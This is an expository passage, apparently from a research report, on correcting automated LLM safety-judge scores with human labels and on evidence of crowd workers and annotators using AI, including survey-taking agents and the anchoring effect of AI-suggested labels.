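The false alarm rate is 1 − specificity. The rater in the worked example flags 13.5% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, so the true rate is

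(0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10

The division magnifies any error in the numerator. Dividing by 0.85 increases the error only slightly, but for a judge whose sensitivity exceeds its false alarm rate by only 0.44, as GPT-5.5's did on image questions, the error more than doubles. If the two rates are equal, the judge's flags contain no information and the formula would divide by zero. The formula can also give impossible answers when harm is rare. If the example rater happened to flag only 4% of a very safe model's outputs, the corrected rate would be −1.2%.

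### Adding back the average error

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator runs the automated rater on all the outputs and has people label a random sample of them. The corrected score is the rater's average over all the outputs plus the average, over the sample, of the human label minus the rater's label.

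Suppose the automated rater flags 13.5% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 1,000, people mark 100 as harmful and the rater flags 135. The human rate in the sample is 3.5 points lower than the rater's, so the corrected score is 13.5% − 3.5% = 10%.

Now suppose that, by chance, the sample contains 108 harmful outputs. The human labels alone would give a score of 10.8%. But the rater also flags more of this sample, perhaps 142 outputs, so the difference is −3.4 points and the corrected score is 10.1%. The correction removes most of the sampling error because the rater's flags also reflect the sample's unusually high share of harmful outputs.

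The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the rater works. A bad rater widens the intervals but doesn't bias the result.

### How much are 1,000 labels worth?

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For 1,000 human labels without a rater, it is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.0095

or 0.95 percentage points. With prediction-powered inference and very many rated outputs, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human–rater difference in the sample. That difference is 0 for 94.5% of outputs, −1 for the 4.5% that are false alarms, and +1 for the 1% that are missed harm. Its variance is 0.055 − 0.035² = 0.0538, which gives a standard error of √(0.0538 / 1,000), or 0.73 points.

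This simple version takes the rater's flags at full value, although some of their variation comes from the rater's own mistakes. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the rater:

corrected score = λ × (rater's average over all outputs) + sample average of (human label − λ × rater label)

Setting λ to 0 removes the rater from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the simple version. The best weight here is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error to 0.63 points.

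| Method, with 1,000 human labels | Standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without a rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 0.95 points | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.85 points | 1,260 |
| Prediction-powered, simple | 0.73 points | 1,670 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | 0.63 points | 2,260 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse because it uses the human labels only to estimate the rater's error rates. The labels also give a direct estimate of the harmful-output rate, since 100 of the 1,000 sampled outputs were harmful, but Rogan-Gladen doesn't use it. That estimate is worth 1,000 labels, and adding it to Rogan-Gladen's 1,260 gives the tuned method's 2,260.

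The saving depends on the correlation between human and rater labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the fraction of labels saved is about the square of this correlation when there are many more rated outputs than human labels. In the example the squared correlation is 0.56, so about 440 labels with the rater are as good as 1,000 without it. For Said and Sani's safety judge, the counts given earlier imply a squared correlation of 0.48, which would save almost half of the labels.

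An evaluator comparing two models on the same prompts can apply the method to the difference between their scores. How well it works then depends on how well the automated rater tracks the differences between the human scores. Gao and colleagues tested this on six machine-translation datasets and found that using the same inputs for both systems was generally more efficient than using separate ones.

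These calculations require a reasonably large sample. If 1% of outputs are harmful, 100 labels will contain about one harmful output, and neither the weight nor the confidence interval will be reliable. For small samples, Gao and colleagues offer a test that doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation, though it requires the score differences to be symmetrical.

### The limit on savings

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that in some conditions a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The limit applies to every unbiased method that combines a random sample of human labels with any number of yes-or-no verdicts from the judge, without modelling how the labels and verdicts depend on the prompt.

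The exact condition is that the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's true score. In a safety test, the true score is the share of outputs that are safe. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the rater agrees with the truth on 94.5% of outputs and only 90% of outputs are safe, so 1,000 labels can be worth 2,260. A looser limit still applies. Because the rater makes 0.55 times as many mistakes as the model (5.5% against 10%), the labels can be worth at most 2 / 0.55, or about 3.6, times their number.

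Dorner and colleagues present the result as a warning about new models that are better than their judges. For safety tests, the condition holds when the rater is wrong at least as often as the model is harmful, so even a very good rater can meet it if the model is safe enough. The table keeps the same rater and changes only how common harm is.

| True harmful-output rate | Share of outputs the rater gets wrong | Value of 1,000 labels, tuned weight |
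| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7.5% | 3,630 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2,260 |
| 5% | 5.25% | 1,690 |
| 1% | 5.05% | 1,150 |

The limit applies in the last two rows, and at 1% the rater saves almost no labels. The simple version's standard error there is 0.69 points, more than twice the 0.31 points from human labels alone, so tuning the weight matters most when harm is rare.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving either. A program that flagged a random 10% of outputs in the worked example would agree with the truth 82% of the time and report the correct rate on average, but its flags would add no information to the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%.

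Measured savings in human labels have mostly been modest. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, a judge more than doubled the value of the human labels only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, GPT-4 as the judge never achieved this. The earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review rarely found that a judge increased the labels' value by more than 50%.

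Part of the limit comes from forcing the judge to answer yes or no. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts improved every result on MMLU, but the gain stayed below a factor of two for models about as good as the judge. Larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than the task itself, or where there is enough data to train a specialised rater. Judging may be much easier for some kinds of harm, since recognising a threat is probably easier than training a model never to write one.

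### Putting bounds on the rater's errors

With few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible and distort the corrected score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this distortion by keeping the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate within bounds. Subject to those bounds, the method looks for the combination of these two rates and the harmful-output rate that makes all the observed human and judge labels most probable.

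The bounds could come from outside knowledge about the judge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the human-labelled sample, so their method still needs human labels. They use the range that contains each error rate with 75% probability. If a sample of 100 has 10 harmful outputs and the judge flags 9 of them, the method restricts its estimate of the judge's sensitivity to between about 71% and 94%. If the sample has 100 harmful outputs and the judge flags 90, the range narrows to between 86% and 93%.

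The test used responses from Alpaca-7B, an older open model, with Llama 3.3 70B as the safety judge. The method's mean squared error was around 9% lower than that of the best existing methods, about what an evaluator would gain from 10% more labels. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group cut the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce, so most of the improvement came from grouping.

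If the bounds are wrong, they introduce some bias, and rating more outputs doesn't remove it. When harm is rare, the false alarm rate needs the most care. In the worked example, if an evaluator uses fixed error rates instead of ranges, setting the false alarm rate one point too high lowers the corrected score by about 1.1 points, while setting sensitivity one point too high lowers it by 0.12. Shen and colleagues also use the same labels both to set the bounds and to estimate the rate. This worked well in their experiments, but their theory doesn't cover it.

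### Calibrate a judge, or just label outputs?

An evaluator with a fixed number of human labels could use them to score a random sample of the model's outputs directly, without a judge. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues compared this direct approach with using the labels to calibrate a judge. Eight models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and each judged the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 judge-model pairs. The known correct answers stood in for human labels.

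Using a judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs. It never did so on a second benchmark, MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it took four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where 100 calibration labels were as useful as 145 direct ones.

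Running the judge also costs money. In that best pair, the judge was cheaper overall if a human label cost more than about 9 cents. In the other five pairs, the break-even price ranged from 34 cents to $21.55.

These results understate how useful judges are, because Choi and colleagues used the Rogan-Gladen correction, which, as in the example, does not use the labels as direct evidence about the model. A tuned prediction-powered estimate would use that evidence too, so with enough labels to set the weight, the judge would at worst save no labels. For Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, 100 labels would be as informative as up to 125 labels without a judge, instead of 25. But Choi and colleagues also favored the judge by assuming that the evaluator could choose the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for calibration, when nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone has checked them.

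The evaluated model's own confidence can also help, and using it requires no judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident it said it was, sampled from each group in proportion to its size, and combined the results. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Adding roughly 50 labels to the simple random sample would give the same improvement. The confidence figures don't have to be accurate, as long as answers in some groups are right more often than in others. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many of the labels went to small groups.

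### What the corrections assume

The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs that the evaluator wants to score. If people check only the outputs that the rater flagged, they never see the harm it missed. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, found that when an item's chance of being labelled depended on what its label would be, every method was biased, including using human labels alone. Evaluators can sample some groups more heavily, as long as they know the sampling rates and weight the results to match. The rule against reusing training data also applies here. When Song and colleagues broke it with data on house prices, the confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

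The error rates must also carry over to the outputs being scored. This is where corrections are most likely to fail in practice, because a developer may calibrate a rater once and apply the result to later models. In the reversed ranking described earlier, the rater flags 15.9% of the second model's outputs, although only 5% are harmful. Applying the first model's error rates gives

(0.159 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 12.8%

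The second model still looks worse than the first, whose corrected rate is 10%, and the evaluator may now trust this wrong ranking more because it uses "corrected" scores. Using the second model's own false alarm rate of 0.12 gives a corrected rate of (0.159 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12) = 5%.

Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness if the labels come from an old model. Labeling a fresh random sample from each new model fixes the problem in both cases. With three annotators per output, 1,000 labels for the second model would involve about 150 harmful readings, far fewer than the 9,000 needed to build the rater in the earlier example.

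Finally, the corrections treat the human labels as the truth. With the random 5% label errors from the earlier example, annotators mark 14% of outputs as harmful when the true rate is 10%. As labels are added, both corrections converge on 14%, and the evaluator becomes more certain of an estimate that is further from the truth than the rater's uncorrected 13.5%.

Choi and colleagues show that the same algebra can correct the annotators too. If experts find that annotators catch 95% of harm and wrongly flag 5% of harmless outputs, the true rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 10%. This takes a set of outputs whose labels the evaluator really does trust, such as those that several experts have discussed and settled. (Labels that annotators copied from an AI are a harder case, because they may repeat the rater's own mistakes.)

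### May a rater replace the annotators?

Some evaluators don't want to correct a rater's score. They want to know whether the rater is good enough to use in place of another annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. It works as follows:

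1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, check whether the rater or this annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the rater does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the rater. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the rater's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the rater's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
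4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The rater passes if it beats at least half of them.

They tried six LLMs from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. At least one LLM passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. Results also varied within a dataset. In the dataset where experts rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, GPT-4o passed overall, but every LLM failed on four of the ten aspects, often ones that called for emotional or contextual understanding.

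Because of the allowance, a program can pass the test despite serious failures when one label is rare. Suppose three experts label 100 outputs, 10 of them harmful, and make no mistakes. A program that labels every output harmless ties with each expert on the 90 harmless outputs and loses on the other 10. Its share of wins and ties is 0.90, and each expert's is 1.00. With the allowance of 0.2, the program has to beat only 0.80, so it passes without catching any harmful outputs.

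Ratings of whether summaries matched their source showed a similar pattern. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral 7B gave it about as often. The model passed on this criterion, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated with human ratings at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare labels more weight in such cases, and a safety evaluator should nearly always do so.

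Weak annotators also make the test easier, because the rater only has to keep up with them. Suppose there are three annotators, all equally accurate, and everyone's errors are independent. The rater's share minus the annotator's share is then, on average:

(rater's accuracy − annotators' accuracy) × (2 × annotators' accuracy − 1)

A rater that tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. If the annotators are right 95% of the time, the difference is −0.45 × 0.90, or about −0.41, and the rater fails. If they are right 60% of the time, the difference is −0.10 × 0.20 = −0.02, which is well within the allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, so with several hundred outputs the rater would usually pass.

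Calderon and colleagues warn about this misuse. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, to use a smaller allowance and more items. More items wouldn't stop the coin from passing, because they only make it clearer that −0.02 is within the allowance. The allowance would have to fall below 0.02. But readers would see the problem immediately from the agreement figure, because two annotators who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of outputs.

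## How often do annotators use AI?

Human labels can correct a rater's score only if people made the judgements themselves. Estimates of how often paid online workers use AI range from about 1% to more than 80%, because studies differ in their platforms, tasks, detection methods and what they count. The most direct evidence, from workers' own ChatGPT histories, suggests that workers use AI for about 1% of submissions on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. No AI developer appears to have published a rate for the people who label its data.

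### The first estimates

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), the study that Weidinger and colleagues cited, examined 46 summaries of medical abstracts that 44 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers submitted around 1 June 2023 for $1 each. To find the AI-written ones, Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of the examples held back from training.

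The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) at a threshold of 50% probability of AI writing, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% therefore reflects only the choice of threshold. Sampling error is larger, with the two 95% confidence intervals together spanning 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, since at the 98% threshold it flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

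Veselovsky and colleagues chose a summarising task partly because summarising is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the rate of AI use they found was probably much higher than it would have been for most tasks.

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific with about 160 workers, gave no instructions about AI, and estimated the rate of AI use at 33–35% (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Later that month they split another 720 workers into nine groups, most of which tested ways to discourage AI use. In the group with no restrictions, the classifier's estimate was 28%, but only 16% of the workers admitted using ChatGPT. Counting only implausibly fast work and pasted text with remnants of ChatGPT's website gave 11%. Estimates for the same workers on the same task therefore differed by a factor of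 2.5, depending on how AI use was measured.

### Matching chat histories to submissions

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use directly instead of inferring it from workers' text or typing. Their method had four steps:

1. They started with 767 Prolific workers in the US, the UK and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier study.
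2. They asked these workers for their Prolific records, which show when a worker started and finished each study. In all, 425 workers sent them, and 408 had usable records.
3. They looked for submissions during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. Of 712,930 submissions, 12,564 (1.76%) had such an overlap.
4. An LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the overlapping chats and decided whether ChatGPT had supplied material that could answer any part of the study. Unrelated chats didn't count, and neither did help with understanding instructions or polishing an answer whose substance came from the worker.

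ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). All the submissions together came from more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise in the rate.

Yet 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The two figures are compatible because these workers had averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who made that many, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using AI on each, would have an 83% chance of using it at least once.

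The 5% of workers who used AI most, 21 people, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of AI use would have been 0.40%. The published figures imply that even these 21 used ChatGPT on only about 5.5% of their submissions.

Workers who used ChatGPT also tended to use it for only part of a study. In 40% of the assisted submissions, they sent it only one message. In the rest, the time between the first and last message was typically 29% of the time spent on the study. The share of individual answers that came from ChatGPT was therefore probably well below 1%.

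About 53% of the assisted submissions involved AI help with a bounded response, such as a rating, and 58% involved help with free text, with some involving both. The first figure is important for labelling because most labelling responses are bounded, and the 2023 experiments provided no evidence about AI use on them.

AI helped with a bounded response in about 0.5% of all submissions and with free text in about 0.6%, but these figures don't mean that workers are as likely to use AI for a rating as for a paragraph. Almost every study asks for bounded responses, while many ask for no writing. If only one study in ten asked for free text, AI would have helped with free text in nearly 6% of submissions to those studies. Sehgal and colleagues couldn't calculate the real figure because the Prolific records don't contain the questions.

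### How solid is the 1%?

The LLM that read the chats is itself an automated rater, so its false alarms could have outnumbered the few real cases, as happens when harm is rare. Sehgal and colleagues avoided most of this problem by running it only on the 1.76% of submissions that overlapped with a ChatGPT message, so it couldn't have produced a rate above 1.76%, however badly it performed. To check the LLM, the lead author coded a random 100 of the overlapping submissions and agreed with it on 88, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. If all 12 disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be about 0.8%, and if all 12 were misses, about 1.2%. The check is limited because it used one coder and 100 submissions, but the LLM's errors are unlikely to change the overall finding.

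The larger uncertainty is AI use missing from the ChatGPT histories. More than three-quarters of the 408 workers used another chatbot, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, but Sehgal and colleagues didn't collect those histories. If workers used the other chatbots on as many submissions as ChatGPT, and never on the same ones, the rate would double to 2%. Deleted chats would probably be missing too. The total also includes studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of, where they may have had little to answer.

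Other features of the design raise the estimate. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, but in a separate survey only about 63% of Prolific workers did. If the rest never used it and took part in as many studies, the rate across the platform would be about 0.6%. The count also includes AI use that a study allowed or required, and nobody could check whether workers submitted what ChatGPT gave them.

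People who rely heavily on AI may also have stayed out of the study. Only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original study completed it and donated their ChatGPT histories, and someone who regularly pastes Prolific studies into ChatGPT has a reason to decline. Sehgal and colleagues found that donors who later withheld their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who shared them, but that comparison doesn't cover people who never donated. A few workers made most of the assisted submissions, so missing some workers like them could make the measured rate too low. Still, adding another 21 people like the heaviest users would raise the rate only to about 1.5%.

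Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting them for AI use. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The others reported how many statements on a list were true of them, without saying which ones. Some lists included a statement about using AI on a study, and the researchers estimated from the resulting increase in the average count that 14% had done so. This is not significantly different from 11%, so fear of admitting AI use doesn't seem to have affected the direct answers much.

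Both figures look too low, though. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have used it on a study, then at least 43% of all workers have done so. Many people may have forgotten a single use from two years ago or may not think of it as help. (The surveyed workers might also have taken part in fewer studies than the 408, which would leave them fewer chances.)

### Why other estimates are higher

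Two studies from the summer of 2025 found rates of 8–9% on Prolific. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants in three studies. They looked for people who had pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answers required, then compared the keystrokes with the answers by hand. Despite measures to deter this, about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed. The text may have come from a chatbot, another person or a website.

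Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They counted a person as a likely AI user if the person copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%).

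| Source | Platform | Task | Method | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarising abstracts | Text classifier | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summarising abstracts | Text classifier | 33–35% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Three studies with written answers | Keystrokes | About 9% |
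| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Short survey | Pasting and self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Short survey | Pasting and self-report | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | More than 127,000 studies | ChatGPT histories | 1% |

All the figures in the table are effectively shares of submissions, since nearly everyone in the smaller studies took part only once. The share of workers who have *ever* used AI is much higher. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific workers in which roughly a third said they had used AI on open-ended questions, though fewer than 10% did so very often. The share of answers that come from AI could be 30 or more times lower than the share of workers who have ever used it.

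The smaller studies all asked people to write something, whereas Sehgal and colleagues covered whatever tasks workers did. If AI-written text appears in around 6% of the studies that ask for writing, as in the calculation above, the difference in task explains most of the gap between 1% and 8–9%. Sampling error could account for the rest in Xu and Malkin's case, because 4 people out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies.

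Pasting alone is a weak sign of AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions, but in the pilot study it describes, this was the share of people who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open-ended question. In Xu and Malkin's data, 31% of people did so at least once, and many of them met none of the stricter conditions.

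Programs for detecting AI writing can be even less reliable. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four LLMs to pick out AI-written answers in seven surveys. Four of the surveys were from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answers the LLMs flagged in those were almost certainly false alarms.

| Detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–2024 surveys |
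| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 54% |

The share of answers flagged as AI-written rose by 11 to 29 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, depending on the detector. Another method compared each answer with LLM-written answers to the same question. At its strictest setting, it flagged 0.2% of answers from before the release and 2% of those from after. It had few false alarms but probably missed many AI-written answers whose wording differed from the LLM answers used for comparison. It seems likely that AI use increased, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

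Xu and Malkin used the same survey and entry requirements on both platforms, so their gap between 8% and 84% is strong evidence that AI use depends on the platform. It is less clear that 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants were separate people who each used a chatbot. About 41% of them had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some may have worked together or run several accounts. Xu and Malkin could not confirm AI use, and some participants who admitted it may have been clicking at random.

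The highest estimates are now mostly of historical interest because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Some of its workers have presumably moved to other platforms, so rates of AI use there may change.

### Programs that take surveys by themselves

An AI agent can complete an entire online survey without a person's help. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that got past the usual quality checks. He published the result under a title that called such agents a "potential existential threat" to online surveys. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), he told the Association for Psychological Science that groups selling survey accounts could build similar tools, but accepted that people rushing for the payment were probably still the most common source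 of fraud.

Later studies looked for AI agents on real platforms. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on each of the other platforms. The flagged responses were of poor quality and looked more like the output of older scripted bots than of LLMs.

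Prolific funded that study, employs Gordon and built the detection tool. The tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

An independent study partly answers this objection. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their tests to 211 people in person, which showed how often real people fail them. They then used the five best tests on seven platforms and counted anyone who failed at least one.

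| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
| --- | --- |
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the same correction that evaluators apply to a rater's flagged rate gives an agent rate of about 4% for Prolific and 40% for Mechanical Turk. Prolific's result wasn't significantly different from that of people tested in person. The corrected rates may still be too high, because people at home can fail the tests by pasting text or looking up answers. The rates could also leave out people who get a chatbot's help with only a few answers.

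More sophisticated agents might have escaped detection. One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that passed every test it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Few people would run such an agent for profit at that price, though AI is likely to get cheaper.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick also audited one platform by looking at typing speed and pasting, and used a contamination rate of 4.4% to argue that the problem was already substantial. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the audit didn't include the questionnaire, the sampling method or the analysis. They also think the rate is higher than a typical researcher would see after routine quality checks. Above all, they accuse Westwood of confusing three things: people who get AI help with some answers, agents that complete a survey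 after someone hands them the link, and agents that maintain a platform account without human involvement. Rothschild has advised Prolific, and one of his co-authors works there. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's papers, rejected the reply.

The distinction is a good one, and an agent that passes a single survey doesn't show that agents are common on platforms that check identities and track behaviour over time. But 4.4% isn't an implausible rate for people getting help with written answers, since Asher and colleagues found twice that rate with similar methods. Human annotators who consult a chatbot are probably the more immediate concern for labelling, and evidence that agents are rare is little reassurance about these annotators.

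### Labelling for AI developers

The people in these studies mostly answered researchers' questions, but many AI developers get their labels from contractors. Labelling companies have dismissed contractors for using AI, which shows that it happens but not how often.

The closest evidence comes from researchers who hire crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 58 had done so to evaluate a model's outputs, and 44 had noticed AI use in their data. That 44% is a share of researchers, and it counts someone who saw one suspicious answer among thousands the same as someone whose whole dataset was suspect, so it can't be compared with any of the rates above. Researchers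 with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed AI use (60%), perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for.

Some of the Prolific submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined were probably labelling work too. But they grouped rating and classifying with personal experiences and opinions. That category appeared in 55% of the AI-assisted submissions, and the published figures don't show how much of it was labelling.

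AI use could be more common in labelling than in research studies. The work is repetitive, and Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance in longer tasks. A Sama worker who labelled 200 passages in a nine-hour shift had under three minutes to read and label each one. Asking a chatbot would often have been quicker, and would have spared the worker some of the reading. But a chatbot saves less time when the answer is a single click. Some contractors also work in supervised offices or on locked-down computers, and chatbots may refuse to discuss the most harmful material.

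For a single project, the average rate may matter less than who is on the team. Suppose a developer recruits 20 annotators at random from a pool like the one Sehgal and colleagues studied. There's a 64% chance that at least one of them belongs to the 5% who use AI most. If one such annotator labels a twentieth of the data and copies 5.5% of those labels from an AI, the share of the project's labels that are copied rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. An annotator who copied every label would raise it by 5 points.

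## What does AI assistance do to the labels?

When annotators see an AI's answer before choosing their own label, the label tends to move towards it. This improves the label if the AI is right and the annotator would have been wrong, and makes it worse in the opposite case. Nearly all the evidence comes from sanctioned assistance, where the organiser deliberately shows annotators AI suggestions, because researchers can compare people who saw the suggestions with people who didn't. Hidden assistance, where annotators use AI without the organiser's knowledge or against the rules, probably has similar effects, but the organiser can't control which AI they use or when they see its answer.

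### Suggested labels in a subjective task

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the most direct test, with 410 annotators from Prolific and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, people read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied to each, such as mistrust of the vaccine or not wanting to catch the virus. Five people worked on each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them ticked it.

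One group of annotators had no help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a line of text under the quote, as the same text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggestions that the annotators also chose, with ranges covering the three display formats.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No help | With suggestions |
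| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from highlighting. The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators who had suggestions said they understood the task better, but they failed the built-in test questions about as often as those who didn't.

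Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to grade GPT-4 itself, with the F1 score. For a single label, F1 is twice the number of quotes on which GPT-4 and the annotators both used the label, divided by the number of times GPT-4 used it plus the number of times the annotators did. Suppose GPT-4 gives a label to 20 quotes and the annotators give it to 10, with 7 quotes in common:

F1 = 2 × 7 / (20 + 10) = 0.47

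Now suppose that annotators who see GPT-4's suggestions give the label to 18 quotes, 15 of them in common:

F1 = 2 × 15 / (20 + 18) = 0.79

The counts are invented, but the scores come from the experiment. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who worked without help and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the reference labels came from people who had seen its suggestions.

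GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the speakers. With the suggestions, annotators found 19 quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, compared with 4 without them.

It's unclear which set of labels was better, because the task has no answer key. Annotators who have to consider 20 labels per quote will overlook some, and suggestions can help them catch those. Agreement between annotators working without help was low to medium, so the 0.47 may understate GPT-4's accuracy. But the 0.79 is worse evidence, because GPT-4 helped produce the labels it was scored against.

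The annotators were also not experts, and both models are now old. Specialists might accept fewer bad suggestions, and a current model would probably make fewer. The effect could also be smaller for a harmful-or-harmless question, which leaves less to overlook than a list of 20 labels. But any AI, including a newer one, will tend to score better against labels it has influenced.

### Why annotators follow suggestions

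Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they are given, especially when it is plausible. It can easily affect harmful-or-harmless judgements, because many of them have two plausible answers.

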